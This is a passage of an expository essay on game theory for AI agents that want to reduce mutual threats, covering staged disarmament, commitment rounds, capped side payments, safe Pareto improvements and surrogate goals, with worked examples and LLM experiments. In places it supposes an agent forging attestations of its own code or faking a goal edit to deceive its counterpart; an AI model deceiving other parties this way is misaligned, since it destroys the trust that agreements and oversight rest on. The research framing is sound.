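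The result is less favourable when payoffs are smooth. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Their joint payoff is highest when both are at level 1. If both rise from 0.9 to 1, each loses 0.095 from its own step and gains 0.1 from the other's. The net gain of 0.005 is far too little to deter a player from staying at 0.9 to avoid the 0.095 loss. In general, cooperation stops rising where the loss from cooperating slightly more, divided by the gain from the other player doing the same, equals *δ*. In this example that ratio equals the level of cooperation, so with *δ* at 0.8 the best path starts at 0.4 and approaches 0.8.

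Threats could easily have this property, since an agent might lose little by giving up its least useful threats but value the last ones highly. Suppose the loss from giving up a little more rises steadily from 0 at the start to 3 per unit at the end, while the other agent's gain stays at 3 per unit. Two agents with *d* at 0.9 would then stop after giving up 3.6 of their four units. If the loss rose only to 2 per unit, they could approach full disarmament whenever *d* was above 2/3.

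A sudden benefit at the end is worse still. Lockwood and Thomas describe a case in which a player's benefit jumps from 1 to 2 when the other completes its cooperation. Neither ever completes it, however patient they are, so neither receives the jump, and their average payoffs approach 0.5 when 1.5 would be possible. Likewise, if the last fragment of a threat can do nearly all the harm of the whole, destroying 99.9% of it achieves very little.

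Lockwood and Thomas show that players who must take turns can get almost as much as players who move together, if they are patient enough. In the disarmament example, suppose the agents take turns along the fastest path and the encounter continues after each turn with probability 0.9. The agent that goes first averages −1.2, because the encounter may end before the other responds. The other agent still averages −0.44, the same as when they move together.

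An earlier version of their paper found that the players do better when their steps are slightly reversible. Reversibility makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat can undo part of what it has already done, but it also lets the other player do the same in response. When steps are only slightly reversible, the second effect is larger. This result depends on the other player being able to respond. If B can rebuild its threats after the encounter ends, A can no longer respond, and the steps were worthless from the start.

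### When the agents cannot measure the steps exactly

Lockwood and Thomas assume that each player sees exactly what the other has done. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, drops that assumption in a similar game in which two players make irreversible contributions to a public project over infinitely many periods. If they observe each other with even an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise, neither ever contributes anything.

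A simplified argument shows how such a small error can do so much damage in the disarmament example. Suppose each agent sees the other's step with a random, bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is 0.01 units. If A makes its step smaller by an amount *s*, it saves *s*. B's reading shifts slightly, but B could have got most of the same readings from a full step. The shortfall therefore changes the probability of any particular reaction from B by at most about 40*s*.

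At worst, B responds by keeping everything it has not yet given up. If B has *R* units left, A loses at most 3*R*. The expected loss from a shortfall of *s* is therefore at most 120*sR*, while the gain is *s*. Once *R* is below 1/120, or about 0.008 units, A gains from any shortfall and does best to skip the step entirely. B can work this out, so it has no reason to go below 0.008 units, because A would give up nothing in return.

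This alone would be a trivial loss, since the agents would keep 0.2% of their threats. But both now know that neither will ever give up the last 0.008 units, so those units no longer count towards what B can withhold. When B has 0.016 units left, only the other 0.008 still count, and the same argument rules out giving those up. After about 480 repetitions, the argument rules out giving up any of the four units. A more accurate instrument only increases the number of repetitions.

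The argument relies on several conditions. The steps must be irreversible, so that each agent can punish only by withholding what remains, and what remains must be limited. Each agent must always save something by making a step smaller. Most importantly, a small enough shortfall must be almost undetectable. In the example, the measurement error stays at 0.01 units however small the steps become. If the agents could instead measure each step to within 1% of its own size, skipping half a step would be as easy to detect in the tenth round as in the first, and the argument would fail.

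It also fails if the agents notice any shortfall, however small, with the same probability *q*. Suppose honest steps always pass. Skipping a step of size *s* saves *s*, but with probability *q* it costs the agent the rest of the exchange, which is worth 2*drs*/(1 − *dr*). Skipping therefore doesn't pay if

*dr* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

When *q* = 1, this is the familiar 1/3. The table shows the fastest workable steps for lower values of *q*, with *d* = 0.9.

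| Chance of noticing a skipped step | Smallest workable *r* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| 33% | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 10% | 0.93 | −4.44 |

Poor detection of this kind slows disarmament but doesn't prevent it. Staging depends on whether an agent can make its cheating harder to detect by cheating less. This is a weakness of inspections that estimate the size of a fuel stockpile. Checking a list of numbered warheads avoids it, because each warhead is either there or not, but brings back the problem of indivisible units.

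### What people do

People often cooperate where these arguments predict they won't, so experiments show how much of the theory depends on exact calculation. In the first experiment by Kurzban and colleagues, 50 students at the University of Arizona played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, each player divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account was worth one token to its owner, and a token in the group account paid each of the five members a third of a token. Each player would earn 50 tokens in a round if nobody contributed and about 83 if everyone contributed everything. But each token a player contributed lowered that player's own earnings by two-thirds of a token, whatever the others did.

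Each round lasted 90 seconds. The players saw one another's current contributions, updated five times a second, but only their final contributions counted. Five groups could raise their contributions to the group account but not lower them. The other five groups could also lower them, so nothing they showed before the last second committed them.

The increase-only groups did not contribute significantly more overall (*p* = 0.27), but their contributions stayed fairly stable over time, while contributions fell from round to round in the groups that could take them back. This is modest support for Schelling's method, since each condition had only five groups. Still, each countdown had a known end, and players who calculated exactly would have contributed nothing.

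Kurzban and colleagues suspected that some players had held back because they saw others giving generously without asking for anything in return. So in a second experiment, with 100 new participants, they varied what players could see. Some saw only the lowest current contribution in their group, so they knew everyone had given at least that much but couldn't see whether there was a generous member to exploit. Others saw only the highest. Most players were willing to match the lowest contribution or give slightly more. Such players can raise a group's contributions in small steps, but one member who refuses to give more can hold back all the rest.

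Binding everyone at once appears to work better than leaving each person to commit alone. Kurzban and colleagues report earlier studies by Chen and Komorita in which players made pledges before contributing. Contributions reached up to 73% of what the players had when a pledge bound the whole group to the same amount, compared with 36% when it bound only the person who made it.

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether starting small helps groups coordinate. Their groups played a game in which a joint effort succeeded only if every member contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some jumped from low stakes to high ones, and some saw the stakes rise gradually. The groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated best once the stakes were high. This only partly supports starting with a step of 0.1 units, because small steps in their game,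 as in a Stag Hunt, had only to overcome mistrust, whereas two disarming agents must also overcome the temptation to cheat.

Lee, Choi and colleagues, including Guéron, came closest to the theory in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (2023). They varied both irreversibility and the quality of monitoring in a repeated game in which people contributed to a public good. Irreversibility lowered contributions in the early periods, and any gap between the two players' first contributions tended to last. Imperfect monitoring made it harder for people to cooperate on condition that the other player did. It lowered contributions throughout, as Guéron's theorem would suggest, but contributions did not collapse completely.

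Lee and colleagues and Kurzban and colleagues used games with payoffs that arrived at different times, which may explain why their results on irreversibility seem to conflict. In Lee and colleagues' repeated game, players earned something in every period, and if they could lower their contributions, they could punish a cheat in the next one. In Kurzban and colleagues' 90-second countdowns, only the final position counted, so a player who could still move in the last second had not committed to anything. Ockenfels, Gallier and Sturm (2024) reached a finding in line with Lee and colleagues', which they state in their title, *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*. A ratchet is a rule that contributions can only rise. A one-shot encounter with a known end is more like the countdown than the repeated game, so two agents in such an encounter would need the ratchet.

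People also cope with noise when they can reverse their choices. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had people play repeatedly while seeing each other's choices either perfectly or imperfectly. The players sustained cooperation in every version, and they used more lenient strategies when monitoring was imperfect. Leniency makes sense when an apparent betrayal may be a misreading, but it is riskier with irreversible steps because an agent cannot recover what it gave up while being lenient.

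### Steps for agents that can edit themselves

Software agents may be able to take steps much faster than people or governments. Lockwood and Thomas point out that the inefficiency in their model disappears as the periods become shorter. If an encounter has a 1% chance of breaking off in any second, and the agents complete ten rounds a second, *d* is about 0.999 and the fastest path gives each an average payoff of −0.004. If the agents know when the encounter will end, however, there is still a last round no matter how fast they go.

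Irreversible steps are harder to achieve with software than with missiles, because deleting a file that contains a threat does not reduce the threat if a copy exists elsewhere. Some digital threats, such as permission to draw on an account, depend on someone else's records. The record-keeper could reduce that permission in stages and confirm each reduction exactly. This would avoid both the copying problem and Guéron's smooth noise, but it requires a record-keeper that both agents trust and that neither can persuade to restore the permission later.

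An agent could also use self-modification to create the steps. B could limit how many units its decision procedure may use, then lower the limit from four to two, then to one, and so on, with no way to raise it again. A would have to verify B's program after each change, which brings back the problem of hidden exceptions and forged attestations. If B can forge the first report, it can probably forge the later ones too, and A could disarm completely while B only appears to. A can verify physical destruction without relying on B's code, so it would do better to watch B destroy units where possible.

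An agent built to calculate exactly may not share people's willingness to match the lowest contributor. But if it can edit itself, it could adopt that disposition, for example by making itself indifferent to gains below 0.01. That would stop the unravelling if its partner could verify the change.

This suggests combining steps with the conditional programs described earlier. The agents could halve their threats nine times and leave only the last 0.008 units to a pair of FairBots. If the FairBots succeed, giving up that remainder raises each agent's payoff by about 0.016. The prospect of this gain gives each agent a reason to take the ninth step, even though it loses 0.008 by doing so. Expecting the ninth step gives them a reason to take the eighth, and so on back to the first. If a failed exchange leaves both agents with the remainder, and nothing else is likely to interrupt them, the FairBots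 need to succeed only about half the time. If one of the FairBots is a disguised DefectBot, the honest agent loses 0.008, rather than the 4 it would have lost to the same deception in a single exchange.

The combination still requires threats that the agents can destroy in pieces. A threat to leak a secret is hard to divide, because leaking is a single act and half a secret may do as much harm as the whole. For threats like that, the agents would have to divide the commitment instead, binding themselves in rounds before the act.

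## Binding oneself in rounds before a single act

An agent that threatens to leak a secret could cap the probability of leaking it at 80%, then at 60%, and so on. During these rounds, each agent only narrows what it may do later, without destroying or handing over anything. After the last round, both act once.

In the disarmament example, each agent could set a ceiling on the units it may keep and lower it round by round, with no way to raise it again. After the last round, both agents would simultaneously choose how many units to keep, up to their ceilings.

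### When more rounds add nothing

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, proved that for a large class of two-player games, many rounds of such narrowing achieve exactly what one round does. An earlier version, *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006), sets out the conditions. Each player chooses from a continuous range, such as 0 to 4 units, and each restriction leaves an unbroken interval of the previous range. Payoffs are continuous and strictly quasi-concave in the player's own action, so each player's payoff has a single peak along its range, possibly at one end, and no flat stretches. The number of rounds is fixed, and each player restricts only its own actions.

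The proof first shows that in every equilibrium outcome, at least one player chooses the action it would have chosen, given the other's, without any restrictions. If neither did, each player would be at one of its own limits. Player 2 could then gain by binding itself instead to a single action slightly closer to the one it would prefer, because player 1 would stay at its limit and not react to so small a change. The same result holds after many rounds, so the players can reach any such outcome in one round by imposing their final limits immediately and leaving them unchanged.

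One round can still be useful. Bade and colleagues describe two countries that compete for mobile capital and so set their taxes too low. If one country binds itself to a somewhat higher tax, the other's best reply is to raise its tax too, and both gain.

The disarmament example meets the conditions, because *a* − 3*b* rises steadily with *a*. But B always does best to keep as many units as its ceiling allows, whatever A's ceiling is. If A lowers its ceiling by one unit in the last round, it loses 1 and B does nothing in return. Neither agent therefore lowers its ceiling in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. They remain fully armed and get −8 each, however many rounds they have.

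This conclusion depends on a fixed number of rounds. If no round is certain to be the last, ceilings have the same effect as destroying threats step by step, since only the ceilings in force at the end count. Two agents with indivisible threats could then use each round to halve the probability of using them. They would need a lottery that neither could rig, and each would have to know that the other would obey the result.

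### Games in which the order of concessions matters

In *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (Dutta and Ishii, 2016), players choose from a finite list of actions and can keep ruling actions out for as many rounds as they wish. According to the 2013 version, each round in which a player rules something out slightly reduces its payoff. A player can also renounce all further commitments without reducing its payoff. The rounds end when every player who could still commit declines to do so.

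In the Stag Hunt, this leads to the efficient outcome. Suppose two hunters get 100 each if both hunt the stag and 80 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the stag gets 20 and the other gets 90. If both expected to hunt hares without committing to anything, either could bind itself to the stag. The other would follow, and the first would get 100, less the small cost of committing. They would not both bind themselves to hares, because either could renounce commitments, still hunt hares and save the cost. If only one bound itself to hares, it would have done better to choose the stag. So both hunt the stag without binding themselves to anything, because the option to commit is enough.

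This result covers equilibria in which the players do not randomise over their commitments. With more than two actions, it also depends on the right to renounce. Dutta and Ishii show that without that right, both players may rule out their best option at the start, because each expects that if it waits, it will have to make the same commitment a round later to avoid something even worse.

They also give a game in which several rounds achieve what one round cannot. The first player's payoffs come first.

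| | Second player chooses *a* | Second player chooses *b* | Second player chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses *a*** | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | −3, 2 |
| **First player chooses *b*** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **First player chooses *c*** | 7, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Without commitments, both players choose *b* and get 1. Both would prefer to choose *a* and get 3, but each is tempted to take 7, the first player by choosing *c* and the second by choosing *b*. They can both get 3 if the first player rules out *c* and the second then rules out *b*. This leaves the first player with *a* and *b*, and the second with *a* and *c*. The second player now does best with *a* whatever the first does, so the first chooses *a* too. The order matters because if the second player gave up *b* first, the first would bind itself to *c*, take 7 and leave the second with −3.

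When both choose *a*, neither player is making its best unrestricted reply. This could not happen in the games that Bade and colleagues study, because a player there could always move a tiny distance towards its best reply without provoking a reaction. With only three separate actions, no such tiny move exists. Deng and Conitzer have studied similar games, which they call "disarmament games". Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, report that players in those games cannot safely give up too much at once but can reach the desired outcomes in small steps.

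Separate actions alone do not solve the disarmament example, however. In the game above, the second player's concession changes the first player's preferred action from *b* to *a*. In the disarmament example, each agent still does best by keeping everything, whatever the other has ruled out, so the agent that had to bind itself last would refuse.

### Acting in turn

If A acts first and B sees what it did, B can bind itself in advance to a separate response to each thing A might do. Schelling found that a binding promise to disarm if A has disarmed is then enough.

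*Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) describes a mediator who knows who moves when but not what the players want. Before play, the mediator goes through the decision points in a fixed order, offers the player at each one the chance to commit to an action there, and enforces any commitments. With two players, the outcome is always Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for both, if the mediator asks about each decision only after asking about every decision that could follow it, and finishes one branch of the game before starting the next.

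A different order can lead to an inefficient outcome. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 then chooses between two outcomes. With player 1's payoff listed first, the outcomes are (1, 4) or (3, 3) after left, and (0, 0) or (2, 2) after right. If the mediator asks player 1 first, player 1 binds itself to go right, because otherwise player 2 would commit to (1, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, and player 1 would have to go left for a payoff of 1. Both players then get 2, although both could have had 3. If the mediator asks player 2 first, player 2 makes those same commitments, and the payoffs are (1, 4). This outcome is efficient because any other would give player 2 less than 4, but player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

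In the disarmament example, the second mover could likewise insist on keeping two units while the first gives up all four. Efficiency is a weak requirement here, since it allows the second mover to take most of the gain.

Arieli and colleagues construct a four-player sequence of moves for which every order of asking the players leads to an inefficient outcome under some payoffs. In the example behind the proof, all four players could get 3, but they end with 1 each. Player 3 is asked first and can keep available either the outcome that gives everyone 3 or the one that gives everyone 1. Player 4 controls another outcome, which would give player 3 a payoff of −3 and everyone else 4. Player 3 can deter player 4 from choosing it by threatening to steer the game to an outcome that is bad for both of them. That threat works only if player 1 would go along with it for a payoff of 2, which player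 1 would do if the alternative is 1 but not if it is 3. Player 3 therefore gives up the outcome that pays everyone 3 to keep its threat believable. The paper leaves the case of three players open.

### Ruling out combinations by joint consent

Players can do much more if they can jointly rule out combinations of actions. In the disarmament example, A and B would both agree to exclude the two cases in which only one disarms, leaving a choice between both disarming and both arming. Both prefer to disarm. Nava (2008) studied commitments of this kind, which take effect only if every player consents. According to Dutta and Ishii, Nava obtained a folk theorem for players who can make joint commitments over several rounds, so very many agreements become possible.

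But neither agent alone controls a combination of actions. A can remove its own ability to stay armed, but it cannot by itself remove only the case in which it stays armed and B disarms. Ruling out that case alone would require something that controls both agents' threats, such as a jointly built successor.

### Promises of payment

Payments are another way to make an agent's incentives depend on what both agents do. Suppose each agent makes a binding promise to pay the other 5 if it keeps its threats while the other disarms. Returning to the choice between keeping all four units and keeping none, the payoffs become:

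| | Second agent gives up all | Second agent keeps all |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent gives up all** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **First agent keeps all** | −1, −7 | −8, −8 |

Giving up everything is now better by 1 whatever the other agent does, so both disarm and nobody pays. Neither agent could gain by making a different promise, so one round of promises is enough in this example. To get B to disarm while A stays armed, for instance, A would have to pay B at least 4, which would cancel the 4 that A gained from its threats.

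In other games, unlimited promises can make outcomes worse. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, analysed a single round in which all players simultaneously promise payments that depend on what everybody then does. The results are not always efficient, even though the players know all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing. Some games that originally have an efficient equilibrium have only inefficient ones once players can make such promises.

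Geffner and colleagues illustrate the danger with an uneven version of Chicken.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. If player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 in that case, swerving would give player 1 a payoff of −19, which is worse than a crash. This seemingly generous promise commits player 1 to going straight whatever player 2 does, just as throwing the steering wheel out of the window would. Player 2 therefore swerves, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. Player 1 has gained 1, player 2 has lost 2, and player 1 never pays the 20.

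One response is to change the timing of the offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in a certain sense, more efficient outcomes survive when two players take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time. Geffner and colleagues instead limit the size of each promise.

### Small pledges over many rounds

Their protocol works as follows.

1. For each possible outcome of the game, each player pledges how much it will pay if that outcome occurs. It can promise the money to other players or promise to destroy it. In one round, a player's pledges for any one outcome cannot exceed a cap, *δ*.
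2. Everybody sees the pledges, which are binding, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step with a new allowance of *δ*.
4. If anyone objects, the pledging ends. The players choose their actions in the game as it now stands, and the pledges for the resulting outcome take effect.

Let *σ* be a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium of the original game, *u*ᵢ(*σ*) player *i*'s payoff in that equilibrium, and *W* the highest total payoff in the game. The main theorem covers any target payoffs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that

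*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = *W*, and *x*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ(*σ*) for every player *i*.

For some cap *δ* > 0, the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player *i* gets *x*ᵢ. In the disarmament example, *W* is 0 and each agent gets −8 if both stay armed, so the theorem covers every pair of payoffs that sum to 0 and are both above −8. For example, both could disarm while B pays A 3.

In a "non-degenerate" equilibrium, every action that a player doesn't use is strictly worse for it than the ones it does use. If players randomise, the equations that determine their probabilities must also have a single solution that shifts only slightly when the payoffs do. After any small enough change to the game, such an equilibrium has a close counterpart with almost the same payoffs.

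The players use that counterpart as a punishment. Suppose two players can keep an old arrangement, which gives each 0, or adopt a new one, which gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2. The new arrangement has the higher total, but player 1 must compensate player 2.

With unlimited promises, player 1 could guarantee that it would choose the new arrangement by pledging to pay an enormous sum if it chose the old one. Player 2 would then get −2 if it held out. If player 2 had made no pledges of its own, player 1 could win its cooperation by pledging slightly more than 1, which would leave player 2 with about −2 instead of its original 0.

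Capping the change to any payoff at 1 per round prevents this. In each of six rounds, player 1 pledges to give player 2 another 1 if both adopt the new arrangement, and by the end the payoffs from adopting it are 4 and 3. If either player departs from the schedule, the other votes to stop and both keep the old arrangement. A player who abandons the old arrangement while the other keeps it loses 2, which is more than anyone can change a payoff in one round. The old arrangement is therefore still an equilibrium after any one surprise, and a player that departs from the schedule gets at most 0.

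For the general proof, Geffner and colleagues need a schedule that eventually makes the target outcome an equilibrium and preserves a punishment at every step. This is hardest when the original equilibrium uses every action with some probability, because any pledge then disturbs the balance that makes players willing to randomise. For two players with at least three actions each, Geffner and colleagues choose pledges whose effects on that balance cancel out at the equilibrium probabilities. The schedule follows a continuous path from the original game to one in which the target is stable, and they show that a single cap is small enough for the whole path.

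The equilibrium used as punishment must remain an equilibrium after a small pledge. In one example, an equilibrium gives two players 5 each, and another outcome would give them 6 each. But the equilibrium is degenerate, because each player would do equally well by switching to a different action. One player can therefore destroy it with a tiny pledge, then stop the process and get 9 while the other gets 2.

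The punishment must also be believable. In the example of the two arrangements, the new arrangement is already stable after five rounds and would give player 1 a payoff of 5 and player 2 a payoff of 2. If player 1 stopped there, returning to the old arrangement would leave both worse off, so player 2 might well settle for 2. Subgame perfection permits the punishment because neither player can gain by abandoning it alone, but two agents that can talk might abandon it together.

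Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that good outcomes are possible. The players still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and the paper suggests a default such as equal shares. Bad equilibria also remain, but they stay close to the original ones because any player can stop after the first round. The paper gives no practical value for the cap *δ*. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the number of players, the largest payoff and the largest number of actions, divided by *δ*, so a tiny cap could require a very large number of rounds.

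### Destroying payoffs by editing goals

A second theorem covers players that cannot pay each other but can pledge to destroy some of their own payoff. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it with small enough pledges, and nobody has to destroy anything in the end.

An agent that can modify itself might do this without money, by editing its goals. In each of five rounds, A and B could each lower by 1 the value they place on keeping all their threats while the other disarms, taking it from 4 to −1. Each agent would then want to disarm if it expected the other to, and to stay armed otherwise, making their dilemma a Stag Hunt. An agent that skipped an edit would gain nothing, because the other would see this and stay armed.

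The result still requires trust. Let *F* be the total amount by which an agent has lowered the value of cheating, and *p* the probability it assigns to the other agent disarming. Disarming gives it −12(1 − *p*), and staying armed gives it (4 − *F*)*p* − 8(1 − *p*). It therefore prefers to disarm when

*p* > 4/*F*.

After five rounds, each agent must be more than 80% confident that the other will disarm. This threshold falls to 50% after eight rounds and 20% after twenty. Extra edits leave neither agent worse off if all goes well, so the agents have a reason to continue after the fifth round. With payments, the agents don't need this confidence, because an agent that is betrayed receives the other's money, which makes disarming the better choice whether or not the other disarms.

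Verifying an edited goal is also at least as hard as verifying a rule for one decision. Payments require less insight into the agents, because an escrow service that holds both deposits has to check only who disarmed, not how either agent reasons. But the service would be an outside enforcer.

### With and without conditional programs

If the agents can read each other's programs and trust what they read, rounds of commitment make no new agreements possible. Kalai and colleagues obtain every feasible and individually rational payoff from a single round of conditional commitments. Staged pledges reach only divisions of the highest total payoff that leave everyone better off than an existing equilibrium. The theorem on pledges also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that conditional commitments can work even when players have private information, but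 Geffner and colleagues leave open whether pledges can.

Rounds of this kind also protect less well against a failed check than steps that destroy threats as they go, because everything depends on the final act. If all of B's limits are fake, A may discover this only after it has disarmed, when it is already at −12.

Without conditional programs, the agents need another way to make each agent's incentives depend on what the other does. They could act in turn, give joint control of their threats to something they both trust, or deposit money that an agent would forfeit by cheating. Rounds are most useful with payments, in contests like Chicken, where a single large promise could force the other agent to yield. The cap keeps each promise too small to work as a threat, and the vote lets either agent stop the rounds before the promises add up to a threat.

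## Making the remaining threats less harmful

Some threats may remain after all of these methods. The agents may insist on different terms and both keep their threats, or one may be unable to show that a threat is gone. They can still edit themselves so that a failed bargain does less damage.

Making threats less harmful is difficult because a threat works only if a failure to agree would cause harm. If A made its own threats harmless, B would have less reason to concede. The aim is therefore to remove most of the harm while both agents keep bargaining as if it were still there.

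### What "safe" promises

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes a way to make threats less harmful for players who delegate a decision to representatives. The players trust their representatives' judgement but cannot predict their choices.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, with or without an army, who either demands the desert or gives way. An unarmed country that faces an armed one gets a payoff of −5, so by default both send armies. The payoffs then resemble those in the game of Chicken.

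| | Second country demands | Second country gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the countries left their armies at home, two rival demands would give each country 1 instead of starting a war, and the other payoffs would stay the same. But the representatives would also behave differently. With no war to fear, each would do best to demand the desert whatever the other did, so both countries would always get 1. A country whose rival would have given way with the armies present would be worse off, getting 1 instead of 2.

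The countries therefore give their representatives a second instruction, which is to go unarmed and treat two rival demands as if they were worth −3 to each side, perhaps because their pay depends on it. The representatives now face exactly the numbers in the table. If they would have fought a war, they make rival demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing changes in the other three cases.

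This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach in game *G*, and let *u* give the players' original payoffs. A modified game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every player,

*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

The players need only two assumptions about their representatives, and do not have to estimate how likely a war was. The first is that strictly dominated options don't affect what the representatives choose. The second is that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption can fail. As Schelling noted, people often coordinate on an option because its name or setting makes it stand out, and Oesterheld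 and Conitzer's model omits such context.

A "safe" improvement is also more limited than it may sound. Rival demands remain as common as before, and a country that would have given way still gets 0. The improvement is safe only if both countries follow the instructions, because one that secretly sent an army would get 5 and leave the other with −5. Each country can make its instruction conditional on the other's, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement if the default gives each player at least its minmax payoff.

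Insisting on safety can also mean passing up a better deal. Suppose two players will end up with either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, with equal chances, and could agree on 3 each instead. Both would gain on average, but the agreement is not safe, because whichever player was going to get 4 would get only 3.

In the disarmament example, both agents can foresee that they will get −8 without an agreement, so any agreement that gives both more is already safe. The idea is more useful when nobody can predict the default, for example when the agents demand different agreements and neither knows whether the other will yield.

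### Moving the threat to a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

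*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

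Suppose that bargaining fails 20% of the time, and that the threatener then carries out its threat at the following costs.

| | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the target if carried out | 100 | 0 |
| Cost to the threatener if carried out | 10 | 5 |
| Target's expected cost | 20 | 0 |
| Threatener's expected cost | 2 | 1 |

If the demands and the chance of failure stay the same, then on average the switch saves the target 20, measured by its original goal, and saves the threatener 1. After the edit, the target also cares about the surrogate, so by its new standards a failure is as bad as before.

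For the threatener to switch, the target must be as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to the original one. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls this concession equivalence, and notes that an agent can achieve it by changing only how it responds to threats, without taking on a new goal. Suppose a concession is worth 50 to the threatener, and carrying out the threat costs it 10 for the original and 5 for the surrogate. If the target concedes to either threat 80% of the time, the original earns the threatener 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38 on average, and the surrogate earns 39. But if the target reasons that the surrogate is harmless and concedes to it only 70% of the time, the surrogate earns 33.5 and the threatener keeps to the original. In this example, the target must concede to the surrogate more than about 78% of the time for the threatener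 to gain by switching.

If both threats require the same resources, the threatener has no reason to switch to the surrogate. The target could give it one by conceding to the original threat slightly less often, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a threatener that fails to notice the surrogate goal then faces a more stubborn target. A surrogate threat that requires fewer resources avoids this problem and also gives the threatener a reason to switch despite some doubt about whether the target's edit is genuine.

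Even a little doubt about whether the target will concede to the surrogate threat can remove the threatener's reason to use it. If the threatener thinks there is a chance *r* that the target will never concede, its expected payoff from the surrogate threat is 39 − 44*r*, which is more than 38 only if *r* is below about 2.3%. Even if carrying out the surrogate threat did not reduce the threatener's payoff, *r* would have to be below 5%. The target also has a motive to fake the edit, so that the threatener switches to a threat the target can safely ignore.

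Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build this disposition into agents that run on language models. One of their methods uses three prompts. The first has the model check whether the situation contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second has the model rewrite the threat as the corresponding ordinary one. The third, in a fresh context that need not mention surrogate goals, has the model respond to the rewritten threat. The fresh context matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the context showed that the threat was harmless. In experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) both worked much better than telling the model to adopt the goal. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects.

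### Renegotiating after bargaining fails

Two agents can also bargain exactly as before and add a clause about what to do if they fail. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call a program with such a clause a renegotiation program. In outline, it works like this:

```
read the other program
if it has no renegotiation clause:
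    respond as my default program would
otherwise:
    work out what our two default programs would do
    if the result is inefficient and both clauses
    propose the same better outcome:
        do my part of the better outcome
    otherwise:
        do what my default program would have done
```

For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it as a war would. If each would have lost 0.1 by fighting, each gains 0.1 by holding the lottery instead.

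DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the incentives with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the second's, and slot 2 is worth the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each user. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both have a clause that selects slot 3 in such a clash, each user gets 1 instead of 0.

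Adding the clause carries a risk, because the other program can read it and might respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume each player is certain that a program that does not end up renegotiating will treat a renegotiation program just as it would have treated that program's default. Under this assumption, both sides gain if the other program proposes the same better outcome, and if it does not, the agent acts as it would have anyway. Adding a clause therefore never lowers a player's expected payoff, even if the player is badly wrong about which program it will meet.

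The two clauses still have to propose the same outcome. To make this easier, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule then picks an efficient one from those in both sets. Each program's set can also depend on the other's. Otherwise, an assistant that always accepted slot 3 might end up with it even when its partner would have agreed to something better.

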